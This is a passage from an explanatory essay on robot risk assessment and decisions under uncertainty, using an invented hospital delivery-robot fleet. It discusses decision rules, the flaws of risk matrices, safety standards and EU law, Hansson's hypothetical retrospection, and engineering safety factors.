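| Upper limit (per million hours) | Worst expected result | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz weight needed to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +$100,000 | Deploy | Deploy | Any |
| 5 | −$500,000 | Refuse | Deploy | Above 0.42 |
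| 10 | −$2,000,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Above 0.74 |
| 15 | −$3,500,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Above 0.83 |

After a year without a serious injury, the upper limit would still depend on the confidence level. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the limit would be 15 at 95% confidence, 10 at about 86% and 5 at about 63%. A hospital using minimax regret could therefore deploy or refuse the robot on the same evidence, depending on how much confidence it demanded, so it should choose the confidence level before it sees the results.

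If the only options are the full fleet or nothing, maximin and minimax regret conflict only when the upper limit lies between about 3.3 and 5.7 per million hours. In that interval, minimax regret is the better rule for a hospital that can absorb the loss, because refusing the fleet also leads to harm through porters' injuries and late medicines. The hospital should compare all its realistic options, including smaller fleets, because adding or removing an option can change the result.

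These rules relax only the second of the five conditions, that evidence supports the probabilities. Most of them still need a value for each outcome, though maximin needs only a ranking from best to worst. Minimax regret depends on the amounts. If an injury costs $690,000 instead of $1,500,000, the largest regret from deploying over the range of 1 to 10 falls to $380,000 and the largest regret from refusing rises to $862,000, so under this rule the hospital should deploy. The rules also need a complete list of outcomes, and widening the range for collisions does not account for a robot that blocks a fire door. A board that cannot put a price on a broken hip, or suspects that its list has serious gaps, lacks the figures that minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule require.

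## Rating hazards by category

A board without those figures can still describe each hazard in words, as most safety assessments of machines do. Assessors list the hazards, rate each one on a few short scales and combine the ratings into a score. They deal with the worst hazards first, then rate the list again, and repeat both steps until every remaining risk seems tolerable.

The usual scales measure severity (how bad the injury would be), exposure (how often people are near the hazard), likelihood (how probable the dangerous event is) and avoidability (whether people could get out of the way). The invented hospital might start like this.

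| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Likelihood | Can people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hits a patient on crutches | Major | Frequent | Low | Hardly |
| Robot stops in a fire doorway during an evacuation | Major | Rare | Very low | Hardly |
| Robot runs over a porter's foot | Minor | Frequent | Low | Usually |

### A robot on a building site

Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues applied this method to the Jackal, a wheeled robot that the company Pomerleau planned to use on a construction site in Montreal (*From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, 2025). Their method begins with a questionnaire, interviews and site visits. They rated 20 hazards, using two levels each for severity, exposure and avoidability and three for likelihood. A flow chart reduces the 24 possible combinations to a risk index from 1 to 6.

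Four hazards scored 6.

| Hazard | Possible harm | Protective measure | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot startles a worker, who trips | Serious injuries | Audible warning or a small flag on the robot | 1 |
| A vehicle or worker crushes the robot | Leak of contaminants | Traffic lanes for the robot | 1 |
| A mechanical or electrical part fails | Burns, explosion, electrocution | Preventive maintenance | 1 |
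| Obstacles on the ground get in the robot's way | Injuries, slipping | Better ground surface, clear paths | 1 |

Of the other 16 hazards, 14 also ended at 1. The robot's strength and speed ended at 2, as did tools falling on the robot.

The exercise produced some cheap and sensible measures, and a team that thought only about collisions might have missed the risk of a startled worker. The scores are less convincing. The four worst hazards all have the lower severity rating, "minor", although the possible harms include electrocution. Only a collision with a worker was rated "major", and it scored 5. After the team proposed obstacle sensors and a safe distance, its severity rating also fell to "minor", even though sensors reduce the likelihood of a collision rather than its severity.

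The published tables are also inconsistent. For six of the 20 hazards, all four ratings are the same before and after the measures, yet the index falls. For example, the index for confusion between the robot's cables drops from 4 to 1. For the robot's strength and speed, the likelihood rating rises from low to high, but the index falls from 4 to 2. Part of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the scoring, not the measures.

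The later scores are also predictions. Belzile and colleagues recommend checking the measures in simulated scenarios on site and then with workers' feedback. Counting how often workers trip with and without the flag would be better evidence than a second round of ratings.

They also stress that a measure can create a new hazard, which is a good reason to repeat the assessment. An audible warning adds to the noise on a building site, and their list includes noise that stops workers from hearing other alarms. In a hospital, the same warning might wake patients at night.

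### Cox's result on risk matrices

Many organisations rate hazards only by likelihood and severity, using a grid called a risk matrix. Each cell has a colour, typically green for acceptable risks, yellow for risks to monitor and reduce if possible, and red for unacceptable risks. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) observed that national and international standards had encouraged organisations to adopt these grids, although little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. He proved that a matrix can rate one risk above another that has a larger expected loss.

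Consider a simple matrix with cut-offs at 0.1 events a year and $100,000 per event.

| | Up to $100,000 | Over $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Over 0.1 a year** | Medium | High |
| **Up to 0.1 a year** | Low | Medium |

Hazard A happens 0.09 times a year and costs $10 million each time, so it is medium. Hazard B happens 0.11 times a year and costs $110,000, so it is high. Their expected annual losses are

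A: 0.09 × $10,000,000 = $900,000

B: 0.11 × $110,000 = $12,100

A's expected loss is about 74 times B's, but a team that works from the top rating down would deal with B first. A cautious board might reasonably give disasters more weight than expected loss does, which would be a further reason to start with A.

Moving the cut-offs would only change which hazards are misranked. Hazards with equal expected losses lie along a curve, because greater severity can make up for a lower frequency, but the borders between cells are straight lines. Wherever a border separates two ratings, some severe hazards just below it have larger expected losses than some milder ones just above it.

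Narrower bands make the errors smaller. If each band covers a factor of ten, a hazard can have almost ten times the expected loss of a hazard rated one cell higher. But the top band for cost often has no upper limit, and then the error has no limit either.

Some assessors number the bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the numbers, which adds another kind of error. Suppose each step up means ten times the frequency or ten times the loss. A hazard rated 5 for frequency and 1 for loss has a product of 5, and one rated 3 and 2 has a product of 6. But the first hazard is 100 times as frequent, while the second causes only ten times the loss per occurrence, so the first has ten times the expected loss despite its lower product.

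The blog Eight to Late (2009), which goes through Cox's proof, explains that a risk matrix can do worse than a random ranking when the more severe hazards are also rarer. One example uses cut-offs of 0.5 events a year and $500,000.

| Events a year | Cost per event | Rating | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |
| 0.40 | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| 0.10 | $650,000 | Medium | $65,000 |

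The hazard with the largest expected loss gets the lowest rating, whereas a random ranking could have put it first. Delivery robots may well fit this pattern, since they often brush past people but rarely cause disasters.

Many matrices also have avoidable faults. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, most of the papers in one review had inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

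The hospital could not use the simple matrix above to decide whether to deploy its fleet. A fleet that causes 1 serious injury per million hours (0.2 a year) and one that causes 10 (2 a year) would both get a "high" rating, although the hospital would expect to gain from the first and lose heavily from the second. A matrix also leaves out the robots' benefits.

### How far assessors agree

Cox also warns that users who agree on the facts may still give the same risk opposite ratings. At 1 serious injury per million hours, a single hospital robot would injure somebody about once in 250 years, but 100 fleets would do so 20 times a year. An engineer thinking of one robot and a regulator thinking of all the fleets could therefore choose words from opposite ends of the scale.

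The software and information company Wolters Kluwer cites two studies of how people interpret risk categories and probability phrases. In 2013 Ball and Watt reported that people who used matrices to rate the hazards of leisure activities and travel gave very different ratings to the same hazard. The ratings still varied widely after long reflection and learning, and Ball and Watt traced much of the disagreement to people's beliefs and worldviews. In 2009 Budescu and colleagues studied how readers understood phrases such as "very likely" in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Readers' interpretations differed from the panel's numerical definitions even when they had those definitions in front of them.

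Neither study tested people who assess robots for a living, and trained colleagues who share examples may agree more closely. The hospital could find out by having two people rate the same list separately before they discuss it. Suppose they rate 20 hazards as low, medium or high, and agree on 12 of them, or 60%. If each uses the three ratings equally often, they would agree on a third by chance. A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

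κ = (0.60 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.4

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The eight hazards on which the two assessors differ are worth discussing, because one may know something that the other does not.

High agreement would not show that the ratings are right. Three of the manufacturer's engineers might all rate a blocked fire doorway as "very low" because none of them has worked in a hospital.

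### Qualitative judgement or coarse arithmetic

An assessor who rates hazards in words may still be calculating expected utility. If "low" likelihood means less than 0.1 events a year and "major" harm means more than $100,000, combining the two ratings is the same calculation with rounded figures, and she needs the same evidence about the accident rate. If the words have no numerical meaning, she avoids false precision, but nobody can tell from later accidents whether she was right.

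Exposure and avoidability are closer to qualitative judgement. A nurse doesn't need to estimate an accident rate to see how many people use a corridor, or that a patient on crutches cannot jump aside. The hospital can act on them directly, for example by routing the robots away from the physiotherapy ward. A combined score can hide these observations. The blocked fire doorway might get a middling score because its very low likelihood offsets its severity, even though likelihood is the rating with the least evidence.

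Pickering writes in *Risk matrices* that people use the grids to state the level of a risk, rank hazards, justify a proposal, and show that a protective measure has worked. Ratings suit some of these purposes better than others.

Category ratings can help a team facing 20 hazards decide where to start, because it takes little precision to put electrocution ahead of dust on the robot. But the team should not follow the order rigidly. If a $50 change would remove a low-rated hazard, the hospital should make the change at once, even if higher-rated hazards remain.

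Ratings also leave a record, in which the reason for a rating matters more than the number. If the hospital writes down that it considered collisions unlikely because staff keep to one side of the corridor, a later assessor can check whether they still do. She would learn almost nothing from a "2" without the reason.

The scores are much weaker as a justification for deployment or as proof that a measure has worked. An assessor who wants a lower score can usually get one by changing a single rating, and in the Jackal tables the scores fell even where no rating changed. Wolters Kluwer argues that time spent deciding between a 3 and a 4 would be better spent mapping out possible accidents and checking that the critical safeguards are reliable. That is good advice for a hospital with only a few days for its assessment. It can use the ratings to sort the hazards, then ask what would stop each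 serious one and whether anybody has tested that safeguard.

### Ethical risk assessment

So far the ratings have mainly covered injuries and damage. British Standard BS 8611, published in 2016, gives guidance on extending the same procedure to ethical harm, which it defines as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". An ethical hazard is a possible source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

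In Robohub's *RoboTED* (2020), the roboticist Alan Winfield describes applying the standard to an imaginary robot teddy bear. RoboTed recognises its owner's face, tells stories, sings, responds to hugs and holds conversations through an internet connection. Parents can use its cameras and microphone to watch and listen to their child remotely. The assessors listed psychological, privacy and transparency, and environmental hazards, rated each risk as high, medium or low, and proposed ways to reduce it.

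An ordinary safety assessment would cover a motorised arm that pinches a finger, but probably not a child who becomes dependent on the toy or is deceived into thinking that it loves her. According to Winfield, the exercise suggested a new function, in which RoboTed says that it needs to sleep. It also led to design changes, showed that the designers should involve users, and ruled out some functions as too risky.

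The sleep function would give a child regular breaks from the toy, which might reduce her dependence on it. But a robot does not need sleep, so the function involves a small deception. Parents may think the deception is worthwhile, as they do with many stories they tell children, and the assessment is useful because it makes this trade-off explicit.

Likelihood is even harder to rate for these harms than for collisions. A hospital can count broken hips, but it has no agreed way to count deceived patients or to compare deception with a bruise. A rating of "medium" for deception therefore mostly reflects how concerned the assessors are. Winfield accepts that the process is subjective, may miss some ethical risks, and works only if the team thinks critically and creatively. His example is fictional, so nobody has observed whether the bear's sleep helps a child.

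The list would be shorter for the hospital's delivery robots. Their cameras may record patients in their nightclothes, and a confused patient may try to follow a robot, believing it has come to help her. Patients who see fewer porters may also have fewer conversations. The hospital can respond to all three hazards without scoring them, for example by deleting images promptly, keeping the robots off the dementia ward and asking patients what they miss.

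### The service-robot standard

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots like the hospital's. A new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is due to replace the one from 2014. National standards bodies voted on a draft in late 2024, and in mid-2026 the final draft was in the approval phase. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, from the testing company Intertek, already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026", so the new edition is probably out or very close to publication.

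ISO's 2024 draft has sections on autonomous decisions, mental stress, people's awareness of the robot and the use of lifts. It also includes a procedure for rating severity, probability and avoidability. Assessors use these ratings to work out how reliable a safety function, such as automatic stopping, has to be. This is better than adding up the ratings to approve a robot, because it gives engineers a target they can test against.

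The revision excludes medical applications. A cart that carries linen doesn't seem to be one, but if the robots also carry medicines or blood, the hospital should ask the supplier which standard applies.

The warehouse has separate guidance. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that a new American standard sets out what users of industrial mobile robots must do to run them safely day to day. Earlier parts of the series cover manufacturers and installers.

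### The legal duty in the European Union

In the European Union, machine makers must assess risks by law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) will apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Under the regulation, the manufacturer must:

1. determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any misuse that people can reasonably foresee
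2. identify the hazards
3. estimate each risk from the severity and probability of the injury
4. decide whether the risk needs reducing
5. eliminate the hazard or reduce the risk.

The regulation requires the maker to design hazards out where possible, then add protection, and only then warn users about the risks that remain. A warning sticker is therefore not enough if the maker could have made the robot safe. The regulation does not require a matrix or any particular score.

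The assessment must also cover hazards from changes a robot makes to its own behaviour after the sale, if the maker intends those changes and can foresee the hazards. This matters for a delivery robot that learns from its whole fleet. If a machine relies on self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, the maker must also follow one of the stricter approval procedures for that system.

The maker must keep its technical documentation for at least ten years. Robots with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on their safety decisions, which the maker must keep for a year. These data are for showing national authorities, on request, that the robot complies, so a hospital that wants to investigate its own near misses still needs a contract that gives it a right to the logs.

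The rules for AI in machinery are less settled. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, report that in May 2026 lawmakers removed machinery from the high-risk rules that apply directly under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation. Until then, makers can rely on technical standards developed under the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that a standard cannot create a protection missing from the law.

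They go too far in saying that the machinery regulation has no equivalent obligations specific to AI, since it already covers self-evolving behaviour and the recording of safety decisions. Their concern is better founded for training data. The AI Act has rules on data governance, while the machinery regulation sets no standard for the quality of the images used to train a robot to recognise a person lying on the floor.

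## Judging arguments that rest on mere possibility

The hospital's assessors had little evidence for rating a blocked fire doorway as very unlikely. They could say only that a robot could stop there and block an evacuation. A nurse who wants the robots might reply that without them, exhausted staff could make fatal errors. Nobody has a probability for either event, or a range that others would accept, but the board still has to decide how much weight to give each claim.

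Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls these mere possibility arguments, because they draw a conclusion from the bare fact that something could happen. They come in two forms:

- **Negative.** A can lead to B, and B would be bad, so nobody should do A.
- **Positive.** A can lead to B, and B would be good, so somebody should do A.

Both claims about the hospital are negative. The assessors' claim counts against deploying the robots, and the nurse's counts against refusing them.

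Some mere possibility arguments are worth acting on. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and, for fun, gets ready to fire it at his own head. Somebody warns him that it could be loaded. He has no reason to think it is, but he should put it down because he loses nothing by doing so.

The hospital cannot accept every such argument, though, because people can construct an unlimited number of them. Hansson points out that almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war. A rule against anything that could kill somebody would forbid every option the board has. If the board accepts both claims about the robots, it must neither deploy them nor refuse them. Delay would leave staff exhausted in the meantime, and even a single robot on a restricted trial could block a door.

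Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody has raised, and against picking those that support a view one already holds. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), he adds that a biased selection is especially likely when one side has resources or passion and the other has neither. This could happen with a mobile robot, because the supplier has a sales team to present the benefits, while probably nobody is paid to consider problems such as how the robot might affect fire doors.

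Hansson has arranged his advice into five steps:

1. Search for possibilities that point the other way.
2. Check all of them against science.
3. Apply two symmetry tests.
4. Weigh how serious the remaining possibilities are.
5. Look for a decision that people could still defend afterwards, which he calls hypothetical retrospection.

### Opposite possibilities and evidence

The hospital could ask a supporter and an opponent of the robots to answer each claim with a possibility that supports the opposite conclusion. For example, a robot might help in a fire by spotting smoke in an empty corridor at night. Robots that keep getting stuck and need rescuing might make nurses more tired. A porter carrying medicines may notice a patient on the floor, so keeping the porters could save a life.

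Scientific evidence can rule out some possibilities. In 1969 people feared that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, would replace all natural water on Earth and end life. Chemists had good reason to doubt its alleged properties, and researchers soon showed that it did not exist.

More often, scientists cannot rule out a harm but can show there is no particular reason to expect it. Studies have found that autism is no more common among children given the MMR vaccine, and nobody has proposed a plausible way for the vaccine to cause it. As Hansson says, it is just as possible that strawberry ice cream causes autism, or that the vaccine protects against it.

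Evidence can also turn a mere possibility into a probability. Suppose the hospital learns that its robots stop wherever they are when the fire alarm sounds, and that each spends 1% of its working time in a fire doorway. If all 50 are running and their positions are independent, the chance that at least one is in a doorway when the alarm sounds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%

The hospital should have the supplier change this behaviour, so that robots clear a doorway before they stop. A robot could still lose power in a doorway at the wrong moment. Suppose a test shows that the wheels lock when the power fails and that two nurses cannot push the robot aside. The hospital would then know how the harm could happen, but not how often it would.

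Suppose the hospital's records confirm that nurses spend part of each night shift fetching supplies. Tired people make more mistakes, so the nurse's claim also passes this check, although nobody knows how many fatal errors the robots would prevent, if any.

The hospital should date its findings and review them, because fears can persist after the evidence no longer supports them. Hansson gives the example of genetic modification. Researchers paused some experiments in 1974 and agreed in 1975 to resume them with safeguards, but decades later some activists still described the technology's effects as largely unknown.

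### The two symmetry tests

In each test, the assessor looks for another possibility, B′, that would cancel the original one. The argument fails the test if she finds a B′ that meets both conditions in the relevant cell.

| Test | Argument against A, because B is bad | Argument for A, because B is good |
|---|---|---|
| **Alternative effects** | With A, B′ is no less plausible than B. Bringing about B′ is at least as urgent as avoiding B. | With A, B′ is no less plausible than B. Avoiding B′ is at least as urgent as bringing about B. |
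| **Alternative causes** | B′ is no less plausible without A than B is with A. Avoiding B′ is at least as urgent as avoiding B. | B′ is no less plausible without A than B is with A. Bringing about B′ is at least as urgent as bringing about B. |

In the test of alternative causes, B′ can be B itself, and then only the plausibility condition matters. "No less plausible" includes cases where people cannot tell which of the two is more plausible.

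Hansson applies the test of alternative effects to insect-sized flying robots, which armies might use in attacks. The robots might also gather intelligence, and countries that know more about each other may be less likely to go to war. A critic could reply that terrorists might use the robots too, and a supporter could answer that spying robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't settle the dispute, but both sides have to state their assumptions when they apply the test.

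He applies the test of alternative causes to the claim that nanotechnology could widen the gap between people who have it and people who do not. Any useful new technology could do the same, including one funded in its place, so the claim is no reason to single out nanotechnology.

**The blocked fire doorway.** For the test of alternative effects, the best candidate for B′ is that the robot spots smoke at night. It would have to be in the right corridor and recognise the smoke before the detectors did, which seems less plausible than a dead robot blocking the doorway. The argument therefore passes.

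The test of alternative causes is harder to pass, because porters can leave carts in doorways too. But anyone can push a cart aside, while a disabled robot's wheels lock, so a blocked evacuation seems more plausible with the robots than without them. The argument therefore passes this test too, at least for the robot as supplied. If the supplier added a lever to release the wheels, people could move a disabled robot much as they would a heavy cart, and the argument would probably fail.

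In the argument about exhausted staff, A is refusing the robots. Refusing them could also lead to a porter finding a patient on the floor in time to save her. Saving her is as urgent as preventing a fatal error, and nobody can say which outcome is more plausible, so the argument fails.

The nurse's argument may also fail the test of alternative causes, because staff could be just as exhausted with the robots. The net benefit of $5 per robot-hour is worth about six minutes of paid work, or 20,000 hours a year, which is about ten full-time jobs. If the hospital takes that benefit by cutting ten jobs, the remaining staff get no extra rest. The nurse could repair her argument by getting the hospital to promise to keep the jobs and give staff the saved time. The hospital would then also keep the porters who notice patients on the floor, but it could not count the same hours as a cash saving.

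An argument that fails loses its force but does not support the opposite course. Hansson's formal schemes do conclude that the opposite course is right, but he concedes in a note that this does not follow when the two possibilities are equally urgent. So the nurse's argument can fail without giving the hospital a reason to refuse the robots.

Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls symmetry arguments "weak and preliminary" because more thorough reasoning will replace them. He suggests they may be useful for building better arguments. In the hospital's case, the idea of a release lever is more useful than the verdict that the fire-door argument passes.

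### How serious the possibility is

For possibilities that pass the tests, Hansson suggests considering whether the danger is new, whether it lacks limits in space and time, and whether it interferes with a complex system that is in balance. These criteria make sense because people have little past experience for judging a new danger, cannot contain an unlimited one, and may be unable to repair a complex system after disturbing it.

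A blocked fire doorway scores low on all three. People have long known about blocked exits, the harm would stay within one building, and clearing the doorway ends the danger. Fatal errors by tired staff are not new either. Both dangers could kill people, so a low score does not mean the hospital can ignore them.

The criteria suit pollutants or self-replicating organisms better than delivery carts, but they do apply to one danger of the fleet. A faulty update could disable robots in hundreds of hospitals at once. Because this danger has no clear limit in space, it deserves more attention than a flat battery in one robot.

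### Hypothetical retrospection

The last step draws on how people talk after accidents. In *Hypothetical Retrospection*, Hansson (2007) observes that companies seldom defend an accident as an acceptable part of maximising total utility. They usually admit that they should have done more, or blame somebody else. He proposes having that discussion before the decision. For each option, the people deciding imagine that one possible future, or branch, has come true. They ask whether their choice would still be morally acceptable, given what they were justified in believing when they made it.

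Hypothetical retrospection differs from trying to avoid regret. An investor who turned down shares in a risky company may regret it when the price soars but still think she decided correctly given what she knew. Under minimax regret, the missed profit would still count against her decision. Hansson's question excludes hindsight because it begins "Given what I then knew", and it relies on the moral values people hold now, not values they might acquire later.

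After one possible outcome has occurred, people can still refer to the others. Suppose a factory owner installs a fire alarm in a temporary building. If it never goes off, he can defend the expense because there might have been a fire. If there is a fire, he may wish he had bought a much more expensive sprinkler system, but he can still defend not buying it, because a fire was unlikely and the cost would have ruled out other investments.

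The people deciding cannot examine every possible future, so Hansson tells them to find, for each option, the one in which it would be hardest to defend. They should also compare the options at the same future date. After a month, the hospital would know what the robots cost but very little about injuries, so it might imagine looking back after two years instead.

If some option is acceptable in every branch, they should choose it. Otherwise, let *f*(*a*, *v*) be how seriously option *a* violates moral requirements when seen from future viewpoint *v*. They should choose the option with the smallest

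max *f*(*a*, *v*), taken over all viewpoints *v*

This resembles maximin, but the probabilities known at the time of the decision can affect *f*. Hansson admits that the formula is somewhat too exact for the judgements that go into it. Betz regards robust decision making as a systematic form of the same idea. The hospital tried this method on 24 possible futures.

For the two claims about the hospital, the hardest branches might be these.

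| Option | Hardest branch | What the hospital could say | Defensible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy the robots as supplied | A dead robot blocks a fire doorway and a patient dies | It knew about the locked wheels and did nothing | No |
| Deploy them with release levers | Moving a dead robot costs 20 seconds and a patient dies | It fitted the levers, tested them and trained staff | Probably |
| Refuse them and change nothing | An exhausted nurse gives a fatal dose | It had no evidence that robots would prevent this, but staff had warned it about exhaustion | Hardly |
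| Refuse them and hire more night staff | The same | It acted on the warning in another way | Probably |

If levers cost $400 per robot, the hospital would pay $20,000 for the fleet. It could easily defend that expense even if there was never a fire. Paying somebody $49 an hour to walk beside every robot would also prevent blocked doorways, but would cost $9.8 million a year, nearly ten times the benefit of the robots. Like the sprinklers, that would be hard to defend if there was no fire, which is much more likely.

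This step rules out both deploying the robots as supplied and refusing them without doing anything about exhaustion, but it does not settle the choice between the other two options. The board must judge whether 20 seconds is an acceptable delay, and people who agree on all the facts may disagree about that. The board should also look for worse possible outcomes. If the full fleet injured two people in its first year, the hospital would struggle to explain why it bought 50 robots when it knew the injury rate could be anywhere between 1 and 10 per million hours.

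### A computer version

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that lets a machine choose in this way. The program represents each branch as a series of events. Each event has a probability and changes one true-or-false fact.

The probability can be a number or a phrase from a scale that Sherman Kent devised for intelligence reports. "Probable" means 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take 5. The scale has no phrase for probabilities between zero and 2%, the range that contains the probabilities of the hospital's worst accidents.

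The program compares every branch of one option with every branch of the others. For a rule such as "do no harm", it asks two questions:

1. Did this branch break the rule when the other did not?
2. Was this option more likely to break the rule than the other option?

If both answers are yes, the branch is not defensible. For benefits, the program checks whether the other branch turned out better and whether the other option had the higher expected utility. It then picks the option whose defensible branches have the highest total probability.

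Kolker and colleagues tested the program on an invented library system. A student is revising the night before an exam, and the system notices that all the other students borrowed the same book. Recommending the book would raise the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but it would use the other students' data without their consent, and there is a 5% chance that they would find out. The researchers ran the case with five sets of values.

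| What counts | Expected utility of recommending | Expected utility of ignoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing (+1) | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−1) | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−5) | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |
| Others finding out outweighs any number of passes | No single scale | No single scale | Ignore |
| Passing (+1), with a ban on misusing data | 0.54 | 0.30 | Ignore |

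In the first three runs, the program was bound to give the same answer as an ordinary expected-utility calculation. When all values are on one scale and there are no bans, the program always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, because the second question protects all of that option's branches.

In the fifth run, recommending the book breaks the ban in every branch, so it is never defensible. Ignoring the book is defensible only if the student passes anyway, which has a 30% probability. The program therefore chose to ignore the book, even though that choice had a 70% probability of being indefensible.

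The program also departs from Hansson's rule when no option is fully acceptable. Hansson would limit how indefensible the worst branch is, while the program adds up the probabilities of the defensible branches. It would therefore select an option with a 1% chance of an indefensible death over one with a 10% chance of an indefensible delay.

Kolker and colleagues also acknowledge that people have to supply the branches by hand, and that a value in a higher class takes priority however small its probability. If the hospital put injuries in a higher class than late medicines, the program would reject any robot that added any injuries, whatever else it achieved. The researchers say the method fits how people reason, but one invented case cannot show whether patients or staff would find the program's choices acceptable.

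### Objections and replies

Hansson argues that it helps to imagine the future and look back on a decision, even though the decision still rests on present knowledge and values. Imagining an actual accident, he says, makes people think more seriously and concretely, and can change their conclusion. That is plausible, but in 2007 he had no data from people using the method. A vivid picture of a patient dying in smoke could also make the board give an unlikely branch too much weight. Board members can correct for this by describing the other branches in equal detail, including the patients who receive their medicines on time.

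The outcome also depends on which branches people imagine. A board that never thinks of the fire door will find the robots easy to defend. Betz cites Hansson's earlier argument that where people draw the line between possible and impossible affects a decision as much as their choice of decision rule. Searching for the hardest branch helps, especially if a porter and the fire officer take part, but neither this search nor an expected utility calculation can account for a harm that nobody involved can imagine.

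Different people may also find different choices defensible. Hansson leaves open whether his method would bring agreement. He notes that after accidents people disagree mostly about who should have acted, rather than about what should have been done, and he hopes that imagining accidents might have a similar effect. That could help people agree on the release levers, which few would oppose after a death, but it is less likely to help them agree on who should bear the risk.

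Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, which other considerations can override. He thinks people may expose someone to a risk if the exposure belongs to a shared social practice of taking risks from which that person benefits overall. The courier gains nothing directly from the robots, but she also endangers patients when she drives her van in the car park, and she may one day be a patient herself. The hospital could defend her exposure on these grounds, though she might reasonably ask whether the exchange is fair.

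Hansson also holds that uncertainty generally widens the range of acceptable choices. A doctor who knows that one drug cures 80% of patients and another 70% should normally prescribe the first, but she has more freedom if those figures are doubtful. A supplier still has reason to test its robots, even though this view seems to reward it for not doing so. People must defend their choices by what they were justified in believing, and "we did not check" is a poor defence after an accident that a cheap test would have predicted.

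The remaining worry is that this approach still relies implicitly on probability. People need some view of how likely things are to judge that one possibility is "no less plausible" than another, or that a branch is too remote to justify sprinklers. Hansson says the plausibility condition is meant to stop people from arguing from mere possibility when they have evidence about likelihood. He also allows probabilities as reasons in hypothetical retrospection, but he does not require a number for every event or use those numbers as weights in every decision.

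The objection is partly right, since ranking possibilities by plausibility is a rough judgement of probability. But ranking them takes much less evidence than estimating the probability of each. To apply the test of alternative causes, the hospital has to find out whether staff can move a broken-down robot as easily as a cart, which two nurses can try in a few minutes. It does not have to estimate how often a robot will break down in a doorway during a fire.

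## Precautions that do not depend on a probability

The release lever would help no matter what had stranded the robot in the doorway, whether a flat battery, a software crash or something nobody has thought of. The hospital would not need to know how often any of these happens. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes four similar practices used in many fields of engineering.

| Practice | Example | For the hospital robot |
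|---|---|---|
| **Inherently safe design:** remove the hazard instead of guarding against it | Fireproof materials in place of flammable ones | A lighter or slower robot |
| **Safety factors:** build in more strength than the expected load needs | A bridge that can hold twice its maximum load | A battery that lasts for two shifts |
| **Self-shutdown:** make the machine stop when something fails | A handle that stops the train if the driver falls asleep | Wheels that lock when the power fails |
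| **Independent barriers:** add defences that still work if the earlier ones fail | A watertight hull, then lifeboats | A rule against stopping in doorways, then a release lever |

These practices can conflict. Locking wheels stop a robot from rolling into somebody, but they also prevent two nurses from pushing it out of a doorway.

### Margins and lifeboats

According to Hansson, engineers use safety factors to cover five sources of failure: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, errors in the theory of how something fails, unknown kinds of failure, and human mistakes.

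Loads and materials vary, so a statistician could in principle give them probabilities. But the rare extremes cause the damage, and ordinary records contain few of them. Suppose staff put 30 kg on the robot on average, with a standard deviation of 10 kg. Two common statistical curves, the gamma and the lognormal, can both fit these figures, and on either curve about 7.9% of loads exceed 45 kg. However, a load above 90 kg, which might overwhelm the brake, occurs once in about 55,000 trips on the gamma curve and once in about 5,100 on the lognormal. The hospital would have to weigh many thousands of loads to find out which curve is right, but the answer hardly matters if the brake can hold 180 kg.

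The other three sources are mistakes or gaps in the analysis itself. Hansson doubts that anyone could accurately adjust a calculation for the possibility that it is wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because an error in the analysis could be disastrous. The Titanic could float with four of its sixteen compartments flooded, and it carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

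An economist could reply that the shipbuilder would save about 70 lives by spending $1 billion on measures that cost $14.2 million per life. But a Bayesian might still buy the lifeboats. Suppose the analysis gives a 1 in 10 million chance of sinking, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly flawed and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, and the cost per life saved falls to about $10 million. If she put the chance of a flaw at 0.1%, the cost per life would be about $90 million and she would leave the lifeboats off. Expected utility can therefore support Hansson's engineer, but only if she estimates the chance that the analysis is flawed, and nobody has much evidence for that estimate.

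In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) find probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, but they recommend safety factors for dangers that cannot be given a meaningful probability. Using both suits the hospital, because its fault tree helped with the shared battery but had no branch for a fire door.

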